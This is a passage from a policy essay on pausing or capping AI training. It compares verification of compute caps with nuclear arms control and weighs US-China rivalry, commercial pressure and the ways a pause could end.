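Supporters of a cap often compare AI chips to uranium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, just as only some countries can enrich uranium, and both activities need large plants, so there is good reason to think inspectors could count chips. But an inspector can test a sample of uranium to learn how enriched it is, while a chip looks the same whether it has been training a forbidden model or recommending films. AI computing has many uses, and the harmful ones are hard to distinguish from the harmless ones. In Vaynman and Volpe's study, almost no agreements covered technologies of that kind.

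A cap on the size of training runs is meant to avoid the need to judge what a model is for. But weapon designers responded to the partial nuclear test ban by moving their tests underground, and AI developers under a cap would presumably respond by putting more effort into algorithms. The way Iran's hidden nuclear programme was discovered suggests that informants would be at least as important for detecting violations as monitoring devices attached to chips.

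### Rivalry, demand and the end of a pause

The United States and the Soviet Union limited several kinds of weapon while each was preparing to destroy the other, so opponents of a pause go too far when they say that rivals will never stop together. But the two countries usually gave up weapons that they no longer needed much or could replace. During an AI pause, existing models could make up for some of the lost revenue, but not for the military advantage that each government hopes to get from the next ones.

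The United States could also slow down alone for a time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from them. This counters the claim that any slowdown would let China win, but the United States would have only about a year, or less if its lead is closer to the 90 days that some people estimated during the cryptography pause.

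Commercial demand is a stronger objection. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA affected a small academic field with hardly any products to sell. AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers and have raised enormous sums on the promise of better models. Letting them keep selling current models during a pause would reduce their losses, but investors paid for growth, and every month of delay would give the companies more reason to lobby to end the pause.

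Opponents also doubt that anyone could end a pause sensibly. Some pauses have outlasted their schedule, like the 2014 halt to gain-of-function funding, but few people had much to gain from resuming that work. The pause in nuclear testing ended suddenly in 1961 because demand for tests was strong. An AI pause is more like the nuclear testing pause. Chips would pile up unless the agreement limited them too, and the AI Futures Project warns that this "dry tinder" could produce very fast progress when the agreement collapsed.

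Under the project's own plan for an international deal, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, a period far longer than any in Gan's examples. To discourage a sudden restart, each side would be able to destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. With a fixed date, both sides know when the pause will end, but that date may arrive before the safety research is finished. Under the 2025 statement, the ban would instead last until scientists agreed, which could let a small group of dissenters prolong it or give a government an excuse to declare that scientists had agreed.
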